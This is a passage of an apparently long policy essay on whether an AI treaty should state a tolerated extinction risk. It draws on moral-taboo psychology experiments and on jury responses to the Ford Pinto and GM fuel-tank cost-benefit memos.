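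De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick's view that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to advocate. They argue that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept this view, because openness changes an act's consequences. If publishing a number would sink a treaty that cuts the probability of extinction by one percentage point, keeping quiet would save 82 million lives in expectation, which is a lot to weigh against the public's claim to know.

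This reply depends on secrecy. Forty governments would struggle to keep the secret, and after a leak voters could object to both the number and its concealment. *Publicity in morality* notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves see strong reasons for transparency in most circumstances.

Defending secrecy also makes people suspicious of whatever else the defender says. Singer now recommends giving roughly 10% of income to charity, a much less demanding standard than he once defended. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan suspects that Singer understates what his philosophy requires because the truth would put people off. The suspicion may be unfair, but someone who has defended esoteric morality will find it hard to dispel. A government known to accept esoteric morality would have similar trouble reassuring people about AI.

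But silence does not always involve secrecy. If ministers agree on a number and put it in a confidential annex because voters would reject it, they fail Kant's test. They do worse if they also announce that the treaty allows no risk. Ministers who ban certain systems without ever settling on a number have nothing to hide, and anyone can read the ban and estimate the risk it leaves.

A society can also decide openly to leave something unstated, as it does when it lets juries give verdicts without reasons. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* defends a similar arrangement for delegating some tragic choices to machines. It argues that making a person answerable for a choice with no clearly right answer can do serious psychological and social harm, but that people should debate openly whether to delegate it. The prudential case would be stronger if its supporters defended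 this kind of open agreement instead of the confidential annex.

### The case that the taboo is right

On the prudential view, public offence is an obstacle for governments to work around. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave reasons to think this offence can be justified. She argued that people value things in different ways as well as in different amounts. They use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child, and each attitude has its own standards of conduct. A price treats a thing as replaceable by anything of equal worth, which suits things that people merely use. Putting a price on a person therefore expresses the wrong attitude, however high the figure.

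Fiske and Tetlock quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who calls weighing a marriage against a pay rise "impoverishing". Anyone who puts a price on a friendship, however high, shows that they have misunderstood friendship.

Ministers who sign the clause tolerate the risk for the sake of certain benefits, which commits them to some exchange between those benefits and human survival, even though a tolerated probability is not itself a price. Anderson also denied that regulators could learn how much danger is fair from the risks people accept at work or in what they buy. Someone who takes a dangerous job may need the wages and still want the law to make the job safer.

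The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked the use of cost-benefit analysis in regulation in *Priceless* (2004). *Your Money or Your Life*, a review of the book in The New Republic, contrasts this method with the precautionary principle, which justifies aggressive regulation even before it is clear that a risk is serious. Ackerman and Heinzerling favoured precaution. They accepted that spending to save a life should have limits, but thought that converting lives into dollars was a poor way to decide how much protection to provide. They also complained that the method makes moral and political decisions look technical. That complaint applies especially to extinction, because a treaty's figure for the acceptable risk would look like an engineering result although nobody has data from which to derive it.

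Another objection is that ministers lack the authority to accept a chance of extinction on behalf of their citizens, let alone everyone else. A patient may accept a one-in-a-million chance of death from an operation, but that is because the life at stake is her own.

Recent campaigns against superintelligence rely on this kind of refusal. *Do not accept* follows the clauses of its mock licence with the reply "You don't have to accept this", and doesn't propose a safer percentage. One clause has the reader accept that AI companies can't stop because someone else might build superintelligence first. The site responds that Cold War rivals recognised nobody could win a nuclear war and negotiated limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Russell signed in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban until there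 is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

The statement is less absolute than it sounds. Scientists can't agree that something is safe without some idea of how safe it has to be, so the statement relies on a tolerated probability without stating it. Someone who held the prudential view could have written that part. The demand for public support is closer to moral refusal, because it leaves the decision to the people at risk. But a strict refuser would have to support a ban on superintelligence even if the risk fell to one in a trillion, and the statement doesn't go that far.

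Those who make the moral case also have to explain why anyone should trust the public's sense of offence, which has changed over time. Fiske and Tetlock mention that wealthy men in the American Civil War could pay others to serve in their place, which seems wrong today. Caplan thinks many popular taboos are silly, and points out that 60% of the people Tetlock surveyed still opposed markets in organs and adoptions after he had dealt with their stated objections. Anderson could reply that they had objected to the sale itself all along, and that their other reasons were easier to put into words. The figure fits either reading, so the moral case has to rest on its arguments about value and authority rather than on how many people feel offended.

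### Leaving a risk and licensing one

Even a complete ban on superintelligence would leave some risk, because someone might build it in secret. Supporters of accepting a numeric risk can therefore say that people who refuse every number are fooling themselves.

The law on murder suggests an answer. Every government knows that some murders will happen next year and that it could prevent a few of them by hiring more police, yet nobody concludes that the criminal code should state a tolerated number. Someone who creates a risk is still in the wrong even if the government fails to remove it. Under a licence, by contrast, developers whose systems fall below the ceiling may go ahead, can cite the treaty in their defence if something goes wrong, and have less reason to make their systems any safer.

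Calabresi's students could have used this distinction. The deity wants permission to kill, which no driver has, and a driver who kills through recklessness can go to prison. But the distinction doesn't fully answer Calabresi, because governments build the roads and license the drivers knowing roughly how many people will die.

The distinction also helps little with AI systems that a treaty leaves legal. If governments forbid only AI control of nuclear launches, they still permit systems that might cause extinction by another route. They may also approve the data centres and buy the developers' services. A state that does this has licensed the risk without putting a number on it. Anyone who refuses a number on moral grounds therefore also has to oppose the dangerous activity, which means supporting something like a ban on superintelligence. People who only want to avoid the political damage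 of stating a number could accept a treaty that allows risky development, as long as the treaty doesn't include one.

A ban could cost lives too, if AI would otherwise have produced new treatments. Fiske and Tetlock describe a simulation in which volunteers who had to answer publicly for licensing a new drug often preferred to delay it, even though the drug would save more people than it killed. Someone who refuses the extinction risk on moral grounds has to defend a similar preference. The usual defence is that killing people is worse than failing to cure them, and the patients would also be at risk from extinction. This defence weakens as the risk shrinks and the number of patients grows.

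### The facts in dispute

Evidence could not settle some of this disagreement, but much of it depends on how people behave. The prudential case holds only if the public would react strongly to a number. If voters would not object to the ministers' clause, governments gain little by leaving it out and lose the benefits of a fixed standard. But if voters would punish anyone who signed it, supporters of a number are asking for a treaty that may never come into force. A mild reaction would not refute the moral case, though its defenders would have to stop claiming that the public shares their objection.

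Supporters also need the public to care how large the number is. They hope that people alarmed by a risk of one in a hundred would find one in a million reassuring. If people object to any ratio attached to human survival, as Fiske and Tetlock's theory suggests they might, negotiators would gain little public support by lowering the figure.

People may also judge governments differently from companies, which profit from the risks they impose on others. Voters can remove a government, and ministers don't usually profit personally from those risks, so a government might get more credit for stating a number honestly. But people also expect governments to protect them, and may be angrier when a government puts a limit on that protection.

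Finally, the prudential case assumes that rules last longer when nobody states the risk behind them. One reason to believe this is Sunstein's point that agreements without a full theory can adapt to new facts. But *Do not accept* describes a rule that had no number and still didn't last. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements, then dropped the promise in 2026, saying that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. A company's voluntary promise is weak evidence about treaties. Still, anyone who thinks that leaving the risk unstated protects a rule has to find rules that lasted for that reason, and not just because few people wanted to break them.

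## How people judge those who trade lives for other goods

Psychologists have tested how people judge someone who weighs a life against money, though their scenarios involved hospitals and insurance companies, not treaties. The results are relevant to how strongly voters might react to the ministers' clause and whether a smaller number would calm them.

### Who takes offence

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues first asked 127 students from campus political groups whether they would allow each transaction on a list, how moral it was and how it made them feel. Five transactions were routine, such as buying food or paying a doctor. The other nine put a price on something many Americans hold sacred. They included buying votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan, and paying someone else to serve your prison sentence.

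The researchers combined the answers into an index of moral outrage from 1 to 7, covering anger, harsh opinions of anyone who would permit the deal, and a wish to punish or avoid such people. Outrage was much higher for the taboo deals, averaging 4.48 compared with 2.68 for the routine ones, but still only a little above the scale's midpoint of 4.

Among the 90 students who fitted clearly into one of four political camps, the taboo deals offended liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the libertarians, of whom there were only 12. The libertarians were angry instead at "moral busy bodies" who invent harms to third parties as an excuse for regulation. They would probably object more to the ministers' clause, because the deals they tolerate are between consenting adults, and a risk of extinction falls on billions of people who never consented.

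Some students also wanted to punish people who tolerated the offence. The questionnaire described an elected student representative who refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights. The more outraged students were by taboo deals, the more harshly they tended to judge this representative, although the correlations were modest (0.29 and 0.36). A government that disliked the clause but signed the treaty for its other provisions might be judged harshly too.

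Reading about the deals also made some students more willing to act. Half the students rated their willingness to campaign against a ballot measure legalising the sale of adoption rights before they saw the list of deals, and the other half did so afterwards. Willingness averaged 4.35 among liberals asked before and 5.68 among those asked after. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people who have merely thought about a taboo trade-off try to reaffirm the value it threatened.

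### The penalty for deliberating

The hospital experiment had 228 participants, and each of them read one version of the story about Robert, the administrator. He faced either the taboo choice between a boy's transplant and $1,000,000 for other needs, or the tragic choice between two boys. In half the versions he found the decision easy and made it quickly. In the others he found it very difficult and took "much time, thought, and contemplation". Outrage at him, again from 1 to 7, came out like this:

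| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Child or money: he saves the child | 1.51 | about 3.4 |
| Child or money: he keeps the money | about 5.1 | 5.71 |
| Child or money: average | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child or another: average | 4.37 | 3.18 |

The two approximate figures follow from the published averages if the groups were equal in size.

Participants thought worse of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between a boy's life and money, but better of him when he was choosing between the lives of two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants took slowness in the second case as respect for a grave decision, but were suspicious of anyone who had to think about the first.

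Research on how people feel when making such choices fits this explanation. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner compared taboo, tragic and routine choices. Taboo choices felt worse than routine ones but were easier to make, while tragic choices felt hard and stressful. The title of another article on taboo scenarios, *What's bad is easy*, expresses the same idea. If most people would reject a trade at once, an official who takes months to decide shows that he sees it differently.

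Deciding slowly increased outrage at Robert by about 1.9 points when he saved the child, but by only about 0.6 when he kept the money. The slow Robert who saved the child scored about 3.4 for outrage, close to the 3.18 for a slow Robert choosing between two children. He lost the unusual goodwill he would have earned by acting at once, but people saw him as a villain only if he kept the money, whether he decided quickly or slowly.

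Participants were also less willing to punish Robert than to disapprove of him. A separate index covered whether he should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment and whether they would end a friendship with him. It averaged 3.01 for taboo choices and 2.67 for tragic ones, both below the midpoint of the scale. The wish to remove an official matters more to a minister than outrage does, and the taboo made only a small difference to this index.

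Another result is more worrying for a government that deliberates in public. Participants' willingness to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign averaged 5.33 after they read about a slow taboo decision, compared with 4.46 after a quick one, and it was close to its highest even when Robert had saved the child. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that readers felt the decision had been close and might go the other way next time, though they admit they thought of this explanation afterwards. Readers may also simply have learned that hospitals were short of organs. If the first explanation is right, ministers who publicly considered tolerating some probability of extinction and then rejected it could still lead people to join campaigns against them.

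If a government publishes two hundred pages on how it chose one in a million as an acceptable risk of extinction, readers who think it was weighing survival against economic growth will see it as they would the slow Robert who kept the money, the most hated of all. Those who think it was weighing lives against lives may admire the same pages for their care. A government that analyses the question at length and settles on a red line would resemble the slow Robert who saved the child. A politician who immediately says that no risk of extinction is acceptable, without any sign of having thought about it, resembles the best-liked Robert, at 1.51. It is unfortunate that people reward this response, because a treaty on AI needs a lot of thought.

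However, the story varied difficulty and speed together, so Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it hard and made it slowly. Voters may not mind that governments often take years over treaties because forty delegations have to agree on the text. They may object only when they learn from the records that ministers were tempted.

### When a statistic gives offence

People might react differently to a tolerated probability than to a price, but Tetlock and colleagues also tested reactions to statistics. In a third experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive deciding where to sell home insurance. Fire or break-ins damaged 10% of houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1% in three others. Some students also learned that the risky towns were 85% Black.

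That detail changed the answers of students who held liberal views on race. Their support for charging the same price everywhere rose to 6.6 on a nine-point scale, while the next highest group averaged 4.94. They were no more likely than others to dispute the figures, but they said the company shouldn't use them even if they were true. If people object to a tolerated probability of extinction for the same kind of reason, governments would not persuade them with better estimates.

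In the fourth experiment, participants set a fire-insurance premium themselves, and some then learned that most residents of the expensive zone were Black. Of the 52 liberals, 27 cut their price, compared with 2 of the 48 conservatives. Liberals who had set their price before learning this also became more eager to attend events such as a rally for racial equality. Voters might likewise accept the clause as a technical safety limit until an opponent explains what it permits.

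In the fifth experiment, 225 students judged either ordinary what-if claims or claims that chance could have changed the life of Christ, for example if Joseph had not believed the angel and had left Mary. Outrage among Christian fundamentalists averaged 5.40 for the claims about Christ and 3.31 for similar reasoning about ordinary people. One of them commented that God would not have left the success of Christ's mission to chance. Some believers could object to an extinction clause for a similar reason, because it treats human survival as a matter of odds. The risk estimate itself would then offend them, even before a government accepted the risk.

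### Small risks to absolute values

People who call a value absolute do not always treat it that way. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested whether such people would still refuse a trade-off when the risk was very small.

In their sixth experiment, 49 people played an American official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper farming in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms were a stomach ache for one eater in a million, death for one eater in a million, the extinction of a wild plant species, or the extinction of several plant and animal species. For each pairing of benefit and harm, participants rated 16 combinations of odds. They also said whether they could approve the wheat if the probability of harm was low enough, or only if there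 was no harm at all.

Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected, their term for sacred, when someone would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then. Values met this definition in 29% of cases when the possible harm was human deaths and 33% when it was the extinction of several species. The table gives the share of cases in which participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

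| Chance of harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
|---|---|---|
| one in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| one in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| one in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| one in 10 | 34% | 8% |

At the lowest risk, the people in the right-hand column approved in 43% of cases, although by their own account they should never have approved. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

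The size of the number clearly mattered, which gives some support to people who want a number in the treaty. But even at a risk of one in 10 million, with a guaranteed benefit, participants with protected values refused more often than they agreed. Cutting the risk a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, raised approval by only 15 percentage points. The ministers' one in a million lies between those two risks. Assuming, generously, that people would treat human extinction like these lesser harms, most of those who hold survival sacred would reject the clause, and making it ten times stricter would persuade only a few of them.

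The seventh experiment varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Its 52 participants considered ten harms, including the extinction of an endangered animal and the refusal of life-saving cancer surgery to someone who couldn't pay. The odds again ran from one in 10 million to one in 10, and the number of occurrences from 1 to 125. People with protected values accepted the smallest risk of a single occurrence more than half the time, and became less willing as either the odds or the number of occurrences rose.

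The size of the harm therefore counts against the clause, despite its low probability. Human extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, and how people respond to 125 dolphins or cancer patients is a poor guide to how they would respond to that.

Baron and Leshner raise the possibility that people treat very low probabilities as zero. If so, part of the tolerance in these experiments comes from rounding, and a campaigner could undo that part by restating the odds as expected deaths. A voter may take "one in a million" to mean "never", but is less likely to take "8,200 expected deaths a year" that way.

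The order of the questions also mattered. Participants with protected values accepted about 36% of the risks when they rated them first, but 18% when they first had to say what they could accept in principle. Baron and Leshner found this hard to interpret but suggested people may have tried to be consistent with their earlier answers. A ratification debate would probably open with the principle, because opponents would want to ask whether any chance of extinction is acceptable before anyone discussed how small it was.

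The results are consistent with those of Tetlock and colleagues, because the wheat participants decided for themselves what to approve, whereas the hospital participants judged someone else's decision. The same person could approve a tiny risk in private and condemn a minister who approved it publicly. The wheat participants also saw all 16 combinations of odds on one screen, which made it easier to notice that one in 10 million is much better than one in 10. Voters would see one number with nothing to compare it to, and many people have little feel for whether one in a million is large or small.

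### Whether anyone could avoid the harm

People also judge a risk by what they think the alternative is. In 2020 the psychologists Jonathan Berman and Daniella Kupor reported six studies with 2,152 participants on choices between harms and social benefits. When people could avoid doing any harm, they were reluctant to do even a little for a benefit. When every option involved some harm, they were much more willing to accept extra harm for extra benefit, even if the extra benefit was no larger than the one they had refused before.

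This suggests that reactions to the clause depend heavily on whether voters believe zero risk is possible. If a ban would remove the danger completely, the ministers are moving from no harm to some harm, which is the step people resist. If existing AI systems have created a risk that no treaty can remove, the ministers are choosing between larger and smaller risks, and people may let them weigh the benefits. *Do not accept* insists that readers don't have to accept the risk, which puts them firmly in the first situation. A government defending a number would have to persuade voters that they are in the second, which means admitting that it can't fully protect them.

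It may be hard to convince people that a trade-off is unavoidable when it involves protected values. In another experiment by Baron and Leshner, 52 people imagined being president of the United States and having to choose which of two programmes to cut, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. Participants said that such choices can always be avoided in 23% of cases where both programmes involved protected values, compared with 12% for ordinary values.

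Those who accepted the conflict called neither cut morally wrong in about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values. This agrees with the hospital experiment, in which participants forgave a careful decision between two children.

A further experiment measured how much harm people would cause to prevent more. In one case, a vaccine saves 1,000 children from an epidemic but kills some others. Someone who cared only about the total number of deaths would use it even if it killed 999. Across eight such cases, the 63 participants were willing on average to cause about 40% to 50% as much harm as they prevented, and those with more protected values would cause less. In the earlier example of treatments that save 50,000 people a year, the clause's 8,200 expected deaths are 16% of the lives saved, well below that average. But the comparison holds only if voters treat a small chance of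 losing everyone like a steady number of deaths, and they have good reasons not to.

### Redescribing the trade

According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often go along with them once someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. Tetlock calls the moral boundary "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

In Tetlock and colleagues' work on the sale of body organs, people softened their opposition if the researchers could convince them that sales would save patients who would otherwise die, that the poor would get help buying organs, and that desperation would not force the poor to sell their own. The trade starts to look tragic when there are lives on both sides of it.

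In Tetlock's survey on markets in organs and adoptions, as Caplan describes it on Bet On It, opposition fell only from 90% to 60% when people were told to assume that the poor received vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income and every other method had failed. No government could arrange such favourable conditions for an AI treaty. It would be asking people to believe in future medical benefits and to trust the companies that promised them.

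In Tetlock's abortion experiment, politicians who gave complex explanations lost their own side's trust but did better with people who were deeply ambivalent about abortion. Opinions about AI treaties are probably less settled than opinions about abortion, so a government that published its reasoning might find more people receptive to it, at least until parties took sides.

A new description may also help less when it comes from some speakers than from others. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, in *From the Commercial to the Communal* (2012), observe that consumers expect health and religious organisations to put communal obligations first, and may be distressed when these organisations adopt openly commercial methods. Citizens presumably expect at least as much of a government deciding whether they survive. A cost-benefit defence of the clause could therefore do more harm coming from a minister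 than from a company.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments in which 4,756 American adults read arguments against crime-surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments both persuaded people, but the moral arguments also made them more likely to see the issue as a moral one, which can make people less willing to compromise. If campaigners against the clause make the moral case early, ministers may find it harder to present a numeric chance of extinction later as a routine safety standard.

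### How far to trust the results

The penalty for deliberating is unlikely to be due to chance, because the statistical effect in the hospital experiment was very strong. A bigger worry is that all 228 participants read about the same administrator and the same sick boy, Johnny, and every taboo version involved the same sum of money. Something particular to that story could have produced the pattern. For instance, a slow decision might seem cruel because Johnny is waiting for a liver. Researchers would need to test different stories to learn whether the result is general, since repeating the questionnaire with new participants would only show whether it is stable.

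The samples are also narrow. Most participants in the studies by Tetlock and colleagues were American undergraduates. Baron and Leshner recruited people online and paid them a few dollars, and more than half of the participants in their wheat experiment were students. Hanselmann and Tanner work in Zurich, so the research is not purely American, but the publics judging a treaty among forty governments may have a quite different sense of what is sacred. Even within one country, the libertarian students hardly reacted to deals that appalled everyone else.

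The participants also had nothing at stake when they condemned Robert, and their moral cleansing consisted of saying that they would volunteer. Mock-jury studies come closer to a real penalty because people decide how much a company should pay, though the company has usually already hurt someone. Voters' other concerns would make the experiments overstate the political cost to ministers who signed the clause, while rivals working to keep the anger going would make them understate it.

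These experiments differ from the clause most in the harm they involve. Tetlock and colleagues studied one identifiable boy who would die without a transplant. Baron and Leshner studied tiny probabilities of losing a plant species or a few people in a million. The clause combines a tiny probability with the loss of everyone, and nobody can safely predict from either experiment how people would judge it.

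### An experiment on the clause itself

Researchers could test the clause by giving each participant a short news story about a government that signs an AI treaty. The treaty would contain a promise to keep the risk of extinction "negligible", a red line, or a ceiling on the risk of one in 10,000, one in a million or one in 100 million a year. Each participant would see only one version, as a voter would, and so could not compare the numbers.

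In the stories where the treaty sets no ceiling on risk, an independent scientist would estimate the remaining risk at one in a million. This would test whether people react differently to an estimate of the risk than to a treaty that tolerates it. If the scientist's figure makes people just as angry as the treaty's, leaving the number out of the treaty won't protect anyone from that anger, because newspapers will print estimates anyway.

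Half the stories would add that ministers had published a long analysis of the risks and benefits. A follow-up could separate the effect of delay from that of temptation by comparing ministers who took two years because of procedure with ministers who took as long because they were torn. Other follow-ups could change the treaty's benefit, from economic growth to medical treatments, and whether a ban would reduce the risk to zero.

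Testing five treaties, each with and without the analysis, requires ten groups. The hospital experiment had eight groups of about 28 people. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, an experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.1 points between two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points, which could still matter in a close vote, would require about 400 people in each of the ten groups, or 4,000 in each country. A separate group in each country could answer the original hospital questionnaire to show whether the penalty for deliberating exists there.

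Surveys on AI risk usually measure people's opinions of the danger, but this experiment would measure what they think should happen to the ministers. Participants would rate their outrage, say whether they would vote for the government, and decide whether to give part of their payment to a campaign against the treaty. Donating would cost them money, unlike promising to volunteer.

If outrage fell steadily as the ceiling dropped from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, negotiators could win public support by choosing a stricter number. If all three ceilings provoked about the same outrage, and much more than the red line did, people would be objecting to stating any tolerated probability at all. Some participants should also read an opponent's reply that the one-in-a-million clause accepts 8,200 expected deaths a year, because voters would certainly hear that argument.

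## Company memos that priced deaths, and how juries responded

In the 1970s, engineers at Ford and General Motors calculated how much it was worth spending to prevent a death by fire. Some of their papers later reached courtrooms, where jurors could order the company to pay damages instead of just rating their outrage on a seven-point scale.

### The Ford memo

In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over. The table gives their figures as they appear in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

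| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars to change | 11 million | $11 | $121 million |
| Light trucks to change | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
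| All costs | | | $137.5 million |

The change would have cost $11 per vehicle and brought benefits worth $3.96. The risk was small, at roughly one death per 69,000 vehicles. If Grush and Saunby had priced a death at $700,000 and changed nothing else, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

The memo became notorious through *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones article about a small Ford whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. The magazine reported that Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements because its cost-benefit analysis showed they would not be profitable.

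The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to a summary in *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* on Overlawyered, a website critical of American lawsuits, he found that the memo covered rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions in Pintos, and didn't estimate what Ford would have to pay victims who sued. The memo's figure of 12.5 million vehicles supports him, because that is about a year's sales for the whole American industry, while Mother Jones counted just over two million Pintos on the road. Ford prepared the memo for the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a new rule.

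The $200,000 price of a death came from the regulator too. A teaching case from the Australian business school AGSM attributes it to the regulator's estimate, of which $173,000 was lost productivity. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes instead that Ford took the figure from typical court awards. The regulator's itemised list is better evidence, but Viscusi's main objection applies whichever source Ford used. Both methods mostly count lost earnings, which are far below what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

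The dates also count against the popular story. Ford was already selling the Pinto in 1971, so a memo written in 1973 can't have guided its original design.

### What the Grimshaw jury saw

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at about 30 miles an hour. She died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. In early 1978 a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge made him choose between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial.

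The trial judge excluded the memo, known as the "Grush-Saunby Report", and the jury did not see it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal noted Ford's complaint that Grimshaw's lawyer had alluded to the report afterwards. The appeal judges did not dispute the exclusion, but answered that other documents showed Ford delaying safety features because of their cost. As late as 2015, Viscusi, a specialist in this field, wrote that lawyers had used the memo in court.

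The jurors heard Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testify that the company weighed deaths and injuries against savings and profits. They also saw an April 1971 report that recommended waiting until 1976 to protect fuel tanks with a "flak suit" or a bladder. Either would cost $4 to $8 a car, and waiting would save $20.9 million. The passages the appeal judges quoted from the report put no price on a death. Ford's own crash tests had already shown the tank failing at 21 miles an hour.

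The judge also kept out accident statistics that Ford hoped would show the Pinto was no more likely than other cars to kill people by fire. He thought they proved little and would confuse the jury.

So the verdict is weak evidence that people punish a company for pricing lives, and much better evidence that they punish one for knowingly leaving out a cheap repair. A later jury in Indiana acquitted Ford of criminal charges over another Pinto fire, in a trial that the law professor Richard Epstein wrote about in 1980. Neither the acquittal nor Schwartz's article changed the popular story much. This is a discouraging precedent for ministers who expect to correct a hostile account of the extinction clause by publishing the full analysis.

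### General Motors and Philip Morris

At General Motors, the engineer Edward Ivey also valued a death at $200,000 in 1973. Viscusi reports that Ivey put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at $2.40 for each car on the road and $2.20 for each new car. The first figure implies one death a year for about every 83,000 cars. Ivey added that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively".

That caveat did not help the company in 1999, when his memo was central to a California trial. A speeding drunk driver had hit Patricia Anderson's Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire severely burned her, her four children and a family friend. Their lawyers argued that moving the fuel tank further from the bumper would have removed the danger for $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, the largest award in any motor-vehicle case. One juror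 told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

Viscusi thinks General Motors set too low a value on a life. At $7 million a life, typical of economists' estimates around the time of the trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 a car. The $77 is in 2000 dollars, but the cost of moving the tank dates from the 1970s. Adjusting for inflation lowers the benefit to about $20 a car, which is still more than twice that cost, so a better cost-benefit analysis would have favored moving the tank.

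Philip Morris commissioned the consultancy Arthur D. Little to calculate how smoking affected the Czech Republic's public finances. The consultants found that the state gained about 5.8 billion koruna, or nearly $150 million, from smoking in 1999. Most of the gain came from tobacco taxes, but they also counted the money saved on pensions, health care and housing because smokers died early. After the study became public in 2001, Philip Morris apologised for funding and releasing it.

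Ford and General Motors had at least counted deaths as losses, whereas the Czech study counted them as savings. Those savings went to the state, so people can find such a calculation offensive even when the public gets the money. However, people blamed the tobacco company, which had an obvious interest in persuading governments that smoking saved them money.

### Viscusi's mock juries

Real cases differ in too many ways to show how much a jury's anger depends on the company's analysis. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, therefore asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to judge a car maker that had rejected a safer design. He varied what the company had done before it made that decision.

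As Viscusi describes the study, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing a car's electrical system for $40 million, which is $400 a vehicle and $4 million per life saved. Participants learned that courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the problem. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any, and how much.

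In one version the company did no analysis and believed that the risk was not significant. In another it compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 based on court awards. In a third it used $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time. The third company was treated most harshly, although on an economist's view it deserved the most lenient treatment, because it took deaths more seriously than the second and followed official practice. The table also includes two versions from a 2002 follow-up study, with just over 100 people in each.

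| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a life | no lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis, which the company did not use (2002) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis with an explanation of its benefits (2002) | 76% | $1 million |

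Viscusi attributes the $10 million figure to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it. Jurors may agree that a company behaved badly but have no method for turning their disapproval into dollars. If the company valued a life at $3 million and still sold the car, they conclude that the penalty must be well above $3 million to change its behaviour. A company that places a higher value on life therefore gives jurors a higher starting point.

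Anchoring explains only part of the results in the table. Participants in every version saw the $800,000 figure, because it was the families' compensation. The median award was close to that figure when the company had done no analysis, but more than three times as high when the company had used the same $800,000 to price lives. Participants seem to have objected to what the company did with the number, as the theory of taboo trade-offs would predict.

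In the last version, the company explained that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This made the decision closer to a choice between saving some lives and saving others, rather than between lives and money. The median award fell back to $1 million, but 76% of participants still wanted to punish the company. The drop from 85% may be due to chance if the groups had about 100 people each.

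The psychologist Robert MacCoun published a critical comment on the experiment in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2000. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed a book that included both of Viscusi's studies. He noted that ExxonMobil had partly funded the book's research but did not treat this as a reason to reject the findings. He called the finding that jurors penalize competent analysis a striking contribution.

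Feigenson disputed the conclusion that jurors had made a mistake. By the book's economic standard, a company is not negligent if it skips a repair that costs more than the harm it would prevent, and punitive damages should only give companies the right incentives. He objected that this ignores retribution, because jurors may also punish a company for treating people wrongly.

This disagreement matters to the moral case against the clause because, if Viscusi is right, voters who reject a carefully calculated limit on extinction risk are making an error that better education might correct. Under Feigenson's objection, they may understand the calculation and think nobody should have acted on it.

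### How people weigh probability against cost

A more recent set of experiments examined which parts of such a calculation ordinary people care about. American lawyers often define negligence by the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the added probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. In the Ford memo, the burden was $11 a vehicle and the expected harm only $3.96, so by this test the company could reasonably refuse the change.

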